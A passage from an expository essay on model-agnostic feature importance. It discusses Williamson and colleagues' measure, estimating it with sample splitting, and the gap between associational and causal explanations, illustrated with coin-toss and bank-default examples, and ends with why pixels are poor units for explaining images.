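The second column is right about the coins and the letter, but it makes missed payments look unimportant because the letter carries most of the same information. Williamson and colleagues recommend using background knowledge to group features that are likely to be correlated. Grouping missed payments with the letter gives 0.10 for the pair. They also suggest a version based on Shapley values, which would give about 0.06 to missed payments and 0.04 to the letter, so the letter would get credit again.

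To estimate ψ, the analyst trains one flexible model on all the features and another without the feature in question, then compares how well they predict. Because f₀ is the best possible function, a small error in the model changes V only in proportion to the square of that error. With 10,000 rows, sampling error is on the order of 0.01, so a model error somewhat below 0.1 is small enough. In general, the model's error has to shrink faster than n^(−1/4) as the number of rows, n, grows, and no one can be sure that it does for a given process.

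The rows used for training must also be separate from those used for measuring. In simulations by Williamson and colleagues, confidence intervals based on random forests missed the true value too often without this separation, but their coverage approached the intended 95% with it. If a feature may have no importance, the two models must also use different rows from each other, which wastes some of the data.

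Retraining was a poor answer for the refused applicant because it explains a new model instead of the original. That objection does not apply here, because the analyst wants to explain the data generating process rather than either model.

The result is a pre hoc explanation by Ghidini's definition, since it is about the data generating process, but not by Borgonovo and colleagues' definition, since the analyst has to fit models. Watson (2021), in *Explaining Black Box Algorithms*, also blurs the distinction between explaining the data generating process and explaining a model, with a test of conditional independence that is used with learning algorithms and also measures feature importance. Later work continues to mix the two. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Model-Agnostic Importance Measures* (2026) adapts one of Williamson and colleagues' theorems, and *Variable Importance Identification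 Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (2026) uses their definition for yes-or-no targets.

I think the more useful distinction is between explanations calculated from the black box under examination and those calculated independently of it. If the bank estimates ψ with the same kind of random forest it uses to score applicants, both forests may miss the same pattern, so their agreement would prove little. A list of default rates by income band is a much cruder model, but its errors will at least be different.

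### Association and causes

Even perfect knowledge of these measures would leave out much of what people usually mean by an explanation. In the coin example, the target C and the two coins are each 1 half the time, any two of them are independent, and each is determined by the other two. A table of results would therefore look the same if someone had tossed C and the first coin and then set the second coin according to those results. The pair's measure of 1 is correct in either case, but it doesn't show whether C or the second coin is the outcome. Turning the first coin over by hand would settle it, because only the outcome would change in response.

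The same problem arises with the bank's reminder letter. Suppose the "reminder letter" column instead recorded who had lost their job, and that losing a job leads to default only through missed payments. Every number could stay the same, including 0.144 for the column alone and 0 once missed payments are known. But preventing job losses would prevent defaults, whereas stopping the letters would not. The bank would therefore be wrong to dismiss job loss because its conditional measure is 0, even though it would be right to dismiss the letter for that reason.

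A causal account adds the direction of each influence, the steps in between, and what would happen if somebody intervened. Causal discovery is the attempt to infer these directions from data. Many of its methods test which variables are independent given which others, so the difficulties described above apply to them. They also commonly assume that the table includes every common cause of any two recorded variables, and that variables which influence each other don't look independent by coincidence. The coins violate the second assumption, and a method that began by testing pairs would find no influences among them. Even when both assumptions hold, the data often fit several causal diagrams. For job loss and the letter, only an experiment or knowing which came first would show which diagram is right.

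Williamson and colleagues themselves suggest building a causal model from background knowledge when features are highly correlated. They also extend their definition to decisions. The prediction function becomes a rule for whom to treat, and V becomes the average outcome if everybody followed that rule. In the earlier phone call example, borrowers in financial trouble defaulted more often, but a call helped them no more than it helped the rest. If calls cost nothing, the best rule is to phone everyone, and knowing who is in trouble doesn't improve it. Financial trouble is therefore important for predicting default but has no importance for deciding whom to call. The second conclusion depends on causal assumptions such as the backdoor criterion.

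Checking an ordinary predictive model doesn't require a causal account. Such a model learns associations, so it is reasonable to compare it with the associations in its training data. If the bank's phone calls make customers who missed a payment default less than others, a model that lowers its prediction of default after a missed payment is doing what the bank trained it to do. Comparing the model with a causal account would wrongly flag this as an error. But a causal account is needed once the bank plans to stop phoning, or when a borrower asks what would help her repay. Watson holds that explanations must be causal. By that standard, a measure of association only describes the data generating process, and calling it a description would prevent some misunderstandings.

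### Pixels and words

Using any of these measures assumes that the columns of the table are worth explaining, which is true of income and missed payments but not of the brightness of the 300th pixel. The heat maps for the clothing images made sense partly because the images are centred, as Borgonovo and colleagues mention, so the same pixel usually falls on the same part of a garment. If the garments were scattered around larger pictures, each pixel's association with the type of garment would weaken, although a person could recognise the clothes just as easily.

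Much of what matters in a picture also resembles the coins. An edge is a place where two neighbouring pixels differ, and if each is dark half the time, neither pixel alone is associated with the edge. Similarly, "not" reverses the meaning of both "good" and "bad" in a review, so the word alone may have no association with the review's verdict.

Conditional measures don't solve the problem for images. Neighbouring pixels are so alike that each adds almost no information to the rest, so nearly all would be rated unimportant. Knockoffs would require a model of how photographs of clothing look, which would probably be a bigger black box than LeNet. The nearest-neighbour coefficient also requires targets that can be ranked, and kinds of garment have no natural order. An analyst could code each kind as a separate yes-or-no outcome and use a version for several outcomes, such as the one in *A multivariate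 extension of Azadkia-Chatterjee's rank coefficient* (2025), but pixels would still be the wrong unit for measuring importance.

Better units have to come from somewhere else. Williamson and colleagues studied 611 variants of HIV to find which parts of a viral protein determine whether an antibody can neutralise the virus. A protein sequence is a string of letters, like text, and single positions rarely mean much. Biologists already knew which positions belong together, for example because the antibody binds there, so the researchers could measure the importance of 13 groups as well as about 800 individual features. One of the highest-ranked groups was the set of sites where the virus attaches to human cells, which agreed with laboratory experiments. For photographs of clothes, nobody has a comparable list of which pixels form a sleeve. An analyst would normally get one from a neural network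 trained to find sleeves, so the explanation of the data would begin with a black box.
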